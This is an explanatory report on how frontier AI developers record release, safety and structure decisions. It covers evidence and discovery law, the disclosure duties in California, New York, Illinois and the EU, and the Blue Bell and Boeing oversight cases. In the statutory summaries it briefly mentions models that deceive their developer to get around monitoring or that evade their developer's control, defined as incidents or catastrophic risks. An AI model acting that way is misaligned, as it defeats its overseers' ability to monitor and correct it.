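# Record keeping for consequential decisions at frontier AI developers

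## What a decision record is and who can obtain it

A decision record is a dated document that states what an organisation decided, who decided it, the evidence they relied on, the objections raised, and what would reopen the question. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make a growing number of decisions that outsiders may later want to examine, such as whether a model is safe to release, whether to report an incident, and who controls the company. What they write down and who can read it later depend largely on corporate law, the rules of civil lawsuits and the confidentiality of legal advice, most of which developed around other industries.

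Consider an ordinary case in which a developer must decide on Friday whether to release a model. Its last safety test, which measures whether the model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon, was inconclusive. The score is so close to the company's own threshold that the testers cannot tell which side the model falls on, and repeating the test would take two weeks. On Friday afternoon, the executives in charge release the model with tighter monitoring.

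By the following week, four things exist that are easy to confuse. The decision is those executives' choice to release the model on that date, with monitoring. The evidence is the score, its margin of error and whatever the testers did not have time to try. The deliberation is everything people said before the decision, including one tester's chat message asking for the repeat and the answer she got. The explanation is what the company says afterwards, whether in the document it publishes with the model, to a journalist, or under oath three years later. A good decision record states the decision, points to the evidence and summarizes the deliberation. It is separate from the explanation, which is meant to persuade.

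A company's explanation of a decision can differ widely from the deliberation behind it. In May 2006 the board of Netsmart Technologies, a small American software company, met informally with its bankers and settled on a sale to a private-equity firm, without approaching larger companies in its own industry. Nobody took minutes. The company later told shareholders why the directors had ruled those other buyers out. When shareholders sued, Vice Chancellor Leo Strine of the Delaware Court of Chancery found no credible evidence for that account; the bankers' slides had recommended exploring both kinds of buyer. *In re Netsmart Technologies, Inc. Shareholders Litigation*, by the law firm Duane Morris, reports that a special committee of directors also approved minutes for ten of its meetings in one sitting, going back more than four months. Strine called the company's minute-taking "not confidence-inspiring",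 and Dorsey & Whitney's *Best Practices for Corporate Minutes* (2009) quoted the remark as a warning to the law firm's clients.

### Why the date of writing matters

A record written when a developer decides to release a model can be better evidence than one compiled two years later, even if the wording is identical. By then, the people involved know how the release turned out and have forgotten some of their concerns, and some have a legal or reputational interest in how the decision is described.

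Memory is least reliable about what people believed at the time of a decision, which is what a decision record exists to capture. In his lecture *Judging Truth from Memory*, Lord Justice Popplewell quotes the English judgment *Gestmin* (2013), according to which we revise our memories of past beliefs "to make them more consistent with our present beliefs". A tester who has since concluded that a model was dangerous will tend to remember having thought so all along. Popplewell also describes a study in which people were questioned about the attacks of 11 September 2001 soon afterwards and then at intervals for ten years. They forgot quickly in the first year and hardly at all after that. He infers that an account first given more than six months after an event is unlikely to get much worse with further delay. This means that by the time a developer assembles a file at its annual review, staff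 have already forgotten most of what they will forget.

American court rules reflect a similar preference. They generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The federal rules, in the text that Indiana University reproduces, make an exception for business records that someone with knowledge made "at or near the time" and that the business kept as a regular activity. A developer will usually need that exception to put its own file before a jury in its own defence. An opponent can generally use the company's own statements against it without that exception, whenever the company made them.

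A record made promptly can still be wrong. Popplewell says people misperceive a meeting as it happens, hearing the agreement they hoped for, or later adopt the version in their boss's follow-up email. He imagines an employee asked to write a note of that morning's meeting "in which the other side gave their agreement". At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a request on Friday evening for a short note on why the team was comfortable with the test result. The law firm Reed Smith describes an English case in which two honest witnesses disagreed about a meeting eight years earlier and a note made near the time supported one of them. The judge tested the note against what the parties had known and wanted at the time, and found it inaccurate. Popplewell thinks judges now rely too heavily on documents over recollection.

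### Three kinds of decision

Safety decisions depend on facts about risk. They include deciding what a test result means, whether a model has crossed a threshold in the developer's safety framework (its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it responds if it finds them), and whether an event is an incident that others should be told about. Structure decisions determine who controls the company, and cover its ownership, its board's powers and any conversion from non-profit to commercial form. Deployment decisions cover releasing a model to the public, letting the developer's own staff use it, and withdrawing it from use.

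The Friday case contains a safety decision and a deployment decision. Nobody knows whether the model crosses the threshold, but the company decided to release it. A record that merges the two decisions will read as though the company had found the model safe, when it actually accepted an uncertainty for reasons that should be written down.

Some decisions leave far more records than others. A public release has a date and a set of launch documents. Internal use of a model can begin without a meeting, when an engineer gives colleagues access, and a choice not to report something leaves no record unless someone writes one. Decisions about corporate structure usually produce the most formal records because boards and lawyers run them, but disputes over them can arise years later, after the people involved have left or fallen out.

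### Who can obtain the record

Whoever writes the Friday record cannot know which of these readers will eventually turn up.

| Reader | Route | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Reports from management; directors' own right to inspect company books | What managers choose to put in front of the board |
| Shareholders | A books-and-records demand under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, often ahead of a lawsuit | A proper purpose; mostly formal board-level documents |
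| Regulators and prosecutors | Reports that a statute requires; summons or subpoena | The agency's legal powers; privilege |
| Opponents in a lawsuit | Discovery | Relevance, proportionality, privilege, protective orders |
| Outside reviewers | Agreement with the developer | Whatever the agreement allows, including redaction |
| The public | Reviewers' published reports; court filings and trial exhibits | Redaction and sealing |

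Unlike the other parties, an outside reviewer depends on the developer's consent. Unless a law requires otherwise, the developer decides how much to show the reviewer and can stop showing it. When an opponent in a lawsuit requests documents, the developer must respond within 30 days, and a judge can compel it to if it does not.

### Discovery, legal holds and privilege

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, allows discovery of any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Rule 34 covers data "stored in any medium", which includes chat messages and test logs as well as minutes. A judge can order that trade secrets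 stay confidential or go only to certain people, but the other side may still receive them.

In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that no privilege for candid self-criticism protects routine safety reviews held before an accident. Kevin Dowling, first mate on a Hawaiian cruise ship, had slipped on deck in 1988 and injured his back. He blamed oil from a leaking fitting and asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee. The company handed over only heavily redacted excerpts from four meetings, arguing that such self-criticism should be privileged, and a jury found in its favour. The Ninth Circuit threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial with the minutes produced. The judges were more sympathetic to protecting investigations of an accident that has already happened, where they thought disclosure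 was more likely to discourage candour.

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting material once a lawsuit or investigation is reasonably expected. Reorganising the company does not end the duty to preserve that material. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, describes the case of NTL, which went into bankruptcy during a securities class action and emerged as two companies. One had the liability for the lawsuit, and the other had the documents and the operating business. The second company upgraded its computers and destroyed a great deal of electronic material. The court still held the first company responsible, partly because an agreement between the two gave it access to the files. It imposed an adverse inference, meaning the court or jury may assume the lost material would have hurt the first company's case. A developer that moves its business out of a non-profit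 could easily lose records it still has a duty to keep in the same way.

Spoliation is the destruction or loss of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), a man sued over a crash in a car that belonged to his landlady. Someone had repaired the car before General Motors heard of his claim, and he lost the case because the company could not examine it as the crash had left it. The federal rule has been more lenient since December 2015 for electronic records, which are nearly all of a developer's records. Before it can order a remedy, a court must find that the party should have kept the data, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that the data cannot be restored or replaced, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015). The court may then order only what is needed to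 cure the harm to the other side, unless there is proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information. With that proof, the court may draw an adverse inference or decide the case against the party.

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. The leading corporate case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Accountants had found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, was paying government officials. The general counsel sent managers abroad a confidential questionnaire and interviewed them and other staff, and the tax authority then issued a summons for the answers. The Court held that the privilege protected the answers, even those from employees well below the top of the company. It also held that the privilege covers what people told the lawyer but not the underlying facts, so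 the tax authority could still question the same employees, and it had already interviewed about 25 of them. By the same logic, copying a lawyer into an email does not make the Friday test score privileged.

The law is less settled on how far the privilege covers internal reviews. In February 2025 a divided Ninth Circuit (2025) panel held that it covered meetings of a board that reviewed incidents at the San Diego County Sheriff's Department. The dissenting judge would have deferred to the trial court's finding about the primary purpose of those meetings. Courts examine purpose closely, and a developer's release committee exists mainly to decide on releases, so the privilege may not cover its meetings.

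Work-product protection is a separate rule for material that a party or its representative prepares because it expects litigation. Under Rule 26, an opponent can sometimes obtain this material by showing a substantial need for it and no other reasonable way to get the equivalent. The lawyer's impressions and theories have stronger protection. The standard example is *Upjohn*, where the general counsel's interview notes mixed what employees said with his interpretation, and the Court refused to order disclosure on an ordinary showing of need. Writing about root-cause analyses, the reports companies make on why something failed, the National Law Review lists whether the document was a routine business practice among the factors courts weigh. A review that the developer's policy requires after every incident will therefore be harder to shield than one that counsel commissions because they expect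 a claim.

### Proof of care, proof of knowledge

Suppose the Friday record includes two testers' view that the model might be over the threshold and the executives' reasons for releasing it with extra monitoring. If the model later helps someone do serious harm, the directors will use the record as evidence that the company looked for the danger and weighed it, while the injured person's lawyer will use it as evidence that the company knew about the danger.

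Decision records can protect a company or be used against it, and both uses are well established. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Documentation Paradox*, Patrick Meson, a bank's in-house lawyer, argues that across much of American law the contemporaneous record "has become the condition of legal protection". Directors accused of failing in their duty of oversight, which requires them to set up a system for learning of serious risks and to act on its warnings, defend themselves with minutes and reports. The Ninth Circuit explained in Dowling's case that such minutes are valuable to a plaintiff because they can reveal whether the company regarded a hazard as dangerous, whether it assigned anyone to repair it, what that person did, and whether the company usually let such things persist. Because most of these points concern the company's response, a record of a danger that the company then did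 nothing about is among the most damaging documents it can have, whereas a record that led to a visible change is much closer to a defence.

Avoiding written records does not solve the problem either. Netsmart's directors had no minutes of the meeting that mattered most, and the judge did not give them the benefit of the doubt. Similarly, 33 Bedford Row's *The Importance of Contemporary Documents* explains that English judges may draw conclusions from a missing document when the document would probably exist if a witness's story were correct and the side relying on that witness has failed to produce it.

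It is harder to tell how the prospect of disclosure affects what people write. The Ninth Circuit thought it had little effect, at least on routine reviews. The judges argued that companies have strong reasons to look for hazards, above all to avoid lawsuits, and that carmakers kept running safety reviews even after a notorious cost memorandum exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court had taken nearly the opposite view in *Upjohn*. When the government argued that fear of liability would send companies to their lawyers anyway, the Court replied that the depth and quality of their investigations would still suffer. It also quoted an earlier judgment's prediction that if lawyers' files were open to opponents, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". The two courts were considering different documents, and neither offered much data. The carmakers'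 example shows that companies kept holding reviews, but not how frankly they wrote them up.

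## What the law requires frontier developers to keep

Frontier developers mostly decide for themselves what to write down, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have begun to prescribe some of it. Their rules cover what a developer publishes about its safety process, what it tells the authorities and how long it keeps certain material. They contain much less about who made a particular decision, on what grounds and over whose objections.

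The three American statutes share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. All three laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The biological test in the Friday case clearly concerns this kind of risk.

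### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, called a frontier AI framework, that covers ten topics, from thresholds for dangerous capabilities to incident response. Developers must review the framework every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new text with a justification within 30 days.

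A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. The system card, a technical document developers already publish with their models, can serve as the report.

Neither document is a decision record. The framework must describe the company's procedure for reviewing its tests and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model". For the Friday release, the transparency report would have to summarize the biological test and its inconclusive result, but it would not have to name the executives who chose to go ahead or mention that a tester had asked for two more weeks.

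SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework commits the company to a signed, written risk decision before every release, releasing a model without one breaks the law. A company with a vaguer framework doesn't face that risk, so the Act gives developers a reason to promise less record keeping than they do.

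The only retention period in the Act applies to redactions. A developer may redact parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and "shall retain the unredacted information for five years". The Act does not specify when the five years begin. The duty does not cover test logs, drafts or chat messages that were never part of the published document, and a company that publishes a short report without redactions has nothing to retain under it. The penalty clause covers failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, failing to report an incident, making misleading statements and breaching the framework. Losing the unredacted text after two years does not clearly fit any of these.

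A large developer must separately send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. If it made no assessments during a period, it has nothing to summarize.

A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office's reporting form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) or loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. Deception counts even if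 no one is hurt, provided the model deceives the developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If a company examines an event and concludes that it need not report it, the Act does not require the company to record that conclusion.

SB 53 comes closest to requiring a record of dissent in its employment provisions. Developers may not silence or punish staff responsible for managing these risks who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a "specific and substantial danger" or a breach of the Act. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel for such warnings, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the warnings and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors who receive those papers have written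 notice of the danger. However, the tester in the Friday case only asked to repeat a test, and might not believe that the release was a substantial danger or a breach. Her chat message falls outside the channel, and the Act doesn't require the company to keep it.

The public can read the framework and the transparency report. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from California's public-records law, although the authorities may share incident and employee reports with the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The exemption applies to the state's copies and does not create a privilege, so an opponent in a lawsuit can still ask the developer for its own copy in discovery. No provision entitles an agency to ask for the test data behind a published summary, so the Attorney General would have to obtain it through an investigation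 or a lawsuit.

### New York's two versions

New York's Legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). The version it passed required a large developer to record, "as and when reasonably possible", every test used in an assessment required by the Act or the developer's own safety protocol, along with the results. The record had to give "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and the developer had to keep it for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

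This provision ties record keeping to the event more closely than any other in these American statutes. In the Friday case, the company would have had to record how it ran the biological test and what score the model received, in enough detail for another laboratory to run the repeat test that the executives did not wait for. It would not have had to record why they did not wait. The text also required the company to write the test records so that an outsider could use them, but gave no outsider a right to see them.

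The developer had to keep an unredacted copy of the safety protocol, with the date of every revision, for the same period, and show it on request to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. The June text also prohibited false statements and knowing omissions in the required documents, and any release that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties, including those for violating the record-keeping duties, ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

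The June text required developers to review their own protocols every year but did not require an outside audit. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, as introduced in March 2025, referred to an audit report and included a section on employee protections. Legislators had removed both by June.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed the replacement, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeals the June text and follows SB 53 almost clause by clause. The only retention duty left is the one in California's law, under which a developer that redacts a published document "shall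 retain the unredacted information for five years". The replacement drops the duty to record tests, officials' access to the unredacted protocol, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the reference to omissions. The maximum penalties are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the penalty clause, like California's, does not mention retention.

In her approval memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", a phrase quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's client alert *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, emphasized industry pressure, citing "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" in his press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Neither account explains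 why the clause on test records in particular was removed. It was among the more specific in the bill, since it named what to record, in how much detail and for how long. A developer could fairly have asked how much detail replication takes, especially for a biological test whose questions may be dangerous to circulate. More likely, the clause was removed because the negotiators used SB 53 as their template and SB 53 has no such clause.

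The final New York law differs from California's in a few ways that affect records. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. A company accused of reporting late will need dated notes of who learned what and when, though the Act does not require it to keep them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that New York has no staff protections of its own, so a developer there has no statutory duty to run an anonymous channel.

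New York also requires large developers to file a statement of ownership. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. Of the state laws' requirements, this comes closest to requiring a record of a decision about company structure. The statement will show who owns the company, but not why the board chose that arrangement.

### Illinois and the outside auditor

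Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It takes effect in January 2027 and repeats most of the California and New York requirements. From 2028 it will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version engrossed for the state Senate's vote, entitles the auditor to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the premises and may restrict note-taking. It must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and keep the unredacted report for as long as a model is deployed, plus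 five years. This is the retention period that New York abandoned, but in Illinois it applies to the auditor's report rather than the tests.

The audit could push developers to keep decision records. Where a company has materially deviated from the requirements, the audit report must include "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale". If the company wrote down its reasons when it departed from its framework, the auditor can check them. Otherwise, staff will have to supply the reasons from memory, up to a year later. But the auditor judges whether the developer complied with the law, and a developer can comply and still make a risky release.

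### The European Code of Practice

In the European Union, the duties come from the AI Act, and a Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. The Code is not legally binding, as the law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* explains, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that signed it in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

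That chapter, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable models. Before placing such a model on the market, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report on the risks it identified, its analysis of them and its mitigations, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In the report, the signatory must also justify accepting the remaining risks and explain when that justification would no longer hold. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that the same risk process applies before a significant update.

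The Model Report is the closest of these documents to a decision record, because a signatory has to give its reasons at about the time it releases the model. However, the company is still making its case to a regulator. In the Friday case, the executives would have to explain to the AI Office why an inconclusive score was acceptable with extra monitoring, but they would not have to mention that a tester had disagreed.

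Measure 9.2 of the chapter lists what a signatory should document about a serious incident, and Measure 9.4 requires it to keep that documentation for at least five years. Under Measure 10.1, it must keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years and give them to the AI Office on request. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Code's separate transparency chapter also sets a ten-year minimum for general technical documentation.

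Measure 10.1 also covers the "key decisions" a signatory makes in assessing and mitigating risk. The company must be able to show these to the AI Office, but it need not keep the information in one place and may compile it when the Office asks. A strict reader could argue that a company can compile only what already exists, so it must have made some note of each key decision at the time. A company could reply that the emails, calendar entries and test results already exist, and that an employee can write the account connecting them after the Office asks.

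The company's reading is at least as natural. The measure does not specify when a signatory must write a note of a key decision or what the note should contain. It requires a signatory to have enough material to reconstruct a decision, which is a weaker duty than recording the decision at the time. A signatory that wants a reliable account of the Friday decision would have to go beyond the measure and write one that day.

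The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 for new models and will take effect in August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, impose fines and require a provider to hand over information. These powers come from the Act, so they also apply to companies that did not sign the Code.

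### Enforcement and possible changes

New York officials are still setting up the offices that will oversee and enforce the RAISE Act. The new oversight office, part of the Department of Financial Services, made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A week later, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The Act cannot be enforced until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

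The New York office could restore some of what the amendments removed. It may adopt rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. This power would less easily cover a rule on test records, because it refers to reporting and publication, while the old clause concerned what a company keeps in its own files.

More officials may eventually see the confidential reports. The New York office can already share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and these documents remain exempt from disclosure under the state's public-records law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, proposes sending them to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

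Federal law could displace the state rules. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes the order as part of a continuing dispute over who should govern AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, is one attempt at a federal statute. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law a month later, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation.

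### Objections and rejected options

Some state provisions give developers good reason to record disagreement without requiring it. SB 53 and its counterparts prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that described the Friday model as below its threshold would need evidence of what its testers had told it that day. In California, once an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to her dismissal or other punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the warning, which is hard to do without dated records.

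None of the five texts plainly requires a developer to record who objected to a release or which alternatives it turned down. For the Friday decision, those records would cover the tester's request and the option of waiting two weeks.

| Regime | What the developer must write | How long it must keep it | Who may see it | Objections and rejected options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and results for each release; incident reports | Five years, for redacted material only | Public; state authorities for incidents and internal use | Not required; staff may report serious dangers through a protected channel |
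| New York, as passed in June 2025 (since replaced) | Safety protocol; tests and results in enough detail to repeat them; incident reports | Deployment plus five years, for the protocol and tests | Public for the redacted protocol; officials for the full one | Not required |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as California, plus a statement of ownership | Five years, for redacted material only | Public; state oversight office for incidents and internal use | Not required; no staff channel |
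| Illinois, with audits from 2028 | Much the same as New York from 2027, plus a yearly report by an outside auditor | Five years for redacted material; deployment plus five years for the audit report | Public for redacted versions; auditor for full ones; state authorities | Not required; the auditor must explain material deviations, and staff have a protected channel |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Model Report; evaluations and mitigations; incident documentation; key decisions, which the company may compile on request | Ten years for evaluations and mitigations; five for incidents | AI Office | Not plainly required, even for key decisions |

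## Board minutes at Blue Bell and Boeing

Delaware corporate law, which governs several frontier developers, requires an officer to record the proceedings of board meetings but has almost no rules about what the record must contain. However, directors whose minutes don't mention a serious danger can face a lawsuit that is otherwise very hard to bring, as shown by the cases over Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream and Boeing's crashed airliners.

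### The duty of oversight

Caremark was a health-care company that paid about $250 million to resolve accusations that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery thought their case weak and approved a modest settlement in 1996, but he also set out directors' duties to their company in his opinion. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*.

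Directors can breach the duty of oversight by completely failing to set up a system for learning about serious risks, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. A developer's board would risk liability for the first kind of breach if it had never arranged to hear about dangerous test results, and for the second if it received the inconclusive biological score, understood what it meant and deliberately ignored it.

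Either way, the shareholders must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Carelessness or a terrible result isn't enough. In *Stone*, a bank paid $50 million in fines after its employees broke anti-money-laundering rules, but the directors still won because they had put procedures in place. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019) repeated Allen's remark that this is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

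Bringing the claim is harder still because it belongs to the company, and a company normally decides through its board whether to sue. Shareholders who want to sue on its behalf must first show that the board can't judge the question impartially, for example because most directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. They must do so with specific facts in their complaint, before discovery lets them question anyone under oath, so they usually look in the board's minutes and papers for evidence of what the directors knew.

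### Blue Bell's silent minutes

In early 2015 Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, recalled all its products, shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce because of listeria bacteria. Health authorities linked its ice cream to eight illnesses, three of them fatal. Managers had earlier warnings from inspectors, who had cited the plants since 2009, when they found condensation dripping into cartons, and from the company's positive listeria tests, of which there were five in 2013 and ten in 2014.

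Jack Marchand, a shareholder, demanded Blue Bell's books and records and built his complaint from the minutes. The board met on 29 January 2014, days after an outside laboratory had twice reported signs of listeria at the Oklahoma plant, but the reports do not appear in the minutes. According to the April minutes, the directors briefly discussed operations at two plants and heard of "a good report" from a Texas environmental regulator. In September the vice president of operations told them that a sanitation audit had gone well. This was the only discussion of food safety in the minutes before the recall. The board met on 19 February 2015, six days after Texas officials notified the company of positive tests, but did not discuss listeria.

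The Court of Chancery dismissed the case. Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, outside audits and managers who regularly reported on operations, so the judge thought Marchand's complaint was that an existing system had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in June 2019. Strine pointed out that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received warnings, but nothing in the minutes suggested that the board had heard them. The court inferred from these gaps that no board-level system existed.

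The manuals and inspections didn't help the directors, because they showed only that managers were nominally following routine rules. General talk about operations didn't help either. Strine reasoned that managers discuss operations at almost every board meeting, so the duty would mean nothing if that were enough. He called food safety "essential and mission critical" for a company that made essentially one product, and held that directors must at least try to monitor such a risk.

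Because the minutes did not mention listeria, the court inferred that the directors had not discussed it, and from the lack of discussion it inferred that they had no system for monitoring food safety. The first inference is reliable only if the minutes are complete. A board may have discussed a problem that its secretary left out, and Blue Bell's directors could have testified to that at a trial. At this early stage, though, the court had to draw reasonable inferences in Marchand's favour, and directors are in an awkward position when they argue that their own approved minutes are incomplete.

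### Boeing and the call without minutes

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor that could fail, had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Pension funds that held Boeing shares sued the directors, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the main claim to proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. She had to treat the funds' specific allegations as true, so the facts in her opinion are their account, much of it drawn from Boeing's documents.

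Boeing's board had five committees, and none of their charters mentioned airplane safety. An internal safety review board dealt with employees' concerns but had no way to report to the directors. In the summer of 2018 a manager at the plant that built the 737 MAX wrote to the head of the programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off". The directors never heard about this warning. Their information came from the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who chose what to send them and when.

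Muilenburg first wrote to the board about the Indonesian crash a week after it happened. The directors first convened on 23 November, on a call that he described as optional, and nobody took minutes. In their talking points for the call, which survive, managers defended the plane and raised doubts about the airline's repair shop. When the full board met for two days in December, it set aside five minutes for eight "watch items", including factory disruption that was delaying deliveries, and another five for a legal memo that covered the crash.

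On 25 February 2019 the general counsel briefed the directors, who decided to delay any internal investigation until regulators had finished theirs or until the board thought one appropriate. The second plane crashed less than two weeks later. An addendum to the minutes records the decision, its date and the circumstances in which the board would reconsider, which makes it the closest thing to a decision record in the Boeing case. It did not help the directors, because it documented their choice not to look into the danger.

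The shareholders also had the directors' emails. Five days after the second crash, a director named Arthur Collins suggested to David Calhoun, the board's lead director, that they devote a whole meeting to quality. He then reminded Calhoun that at Medtronic, a medical-device company where both had been directors, every board meeting had begun with product quality and safety, ahead of financial results. Zurn read these messages as evidence that the directors knew they should have had such a structure. That knowledge was the hardest part of the case to prove, and the evidence for it came from a director who was pressing his colleagues to do better.

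Calhoun had told newspapers that the board met "very, very quickly" after the first crash and considered grounding the planes. No minutes or agendas from between November 2018 and March 2019 mention a discussion of grounding, and Zurn called his account false. *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021), a client note from the law firm Weil, quotes Zurn's general rule that information helpful to directors but "not reflected in the document production does not exist". Directors who asked hard questions but did not record them would therefore appear, at this stage, to have asked none.

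Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers and a claim about Muilenburg's retirement package. Two months later the remaining parties settled for $237.5 million, so no court tested the allegations at trial. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, since the claim belonged to the company, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety and to appoint an ombudsperson for employees' concerns. The settlement was a little over 1% of the $20 billion that Boeing estimated the crashes had cost it, excluding litigation.

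### How a shareholder obtains the minutes

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives shareholders a right to inspect company documents before they sue. A shareholder sends the company a written demand under oath. The demand must have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and must describe that purpose and the records sought with reasonable particularity. The records must relate specifically to the purpose.

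A shareholder investigating wrongdoing also needs a credible basis for suspecting it. In March 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on a demand by Rhode Island's public pension system for Paramount Global's records. McCarter & English's *A New Playbook for Books and Records Demands* explains that the court addressed when news reports based on confidential sources can help supply that basis. Prickett Jones, which won the case for the shareholder, points out that shareholders typically have only public information when they prepare a demand. It argues that if the court had found such detailed reports unreliable, most news reports might have become inadmissible at a section 220 trial. A newspaper report of a dispute inside an AI developer over a release could thus help a shareholder see the board's minutes.

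The company has five business days to reply. If it refuses or doesn't respond, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order inspection. The company may insist on confidentiality and black out unrelated passages. It may also require that everything it hands over be treated as part of any later complaint, which makes it harder for a plaintiff to quote a damaging sentence out of context.

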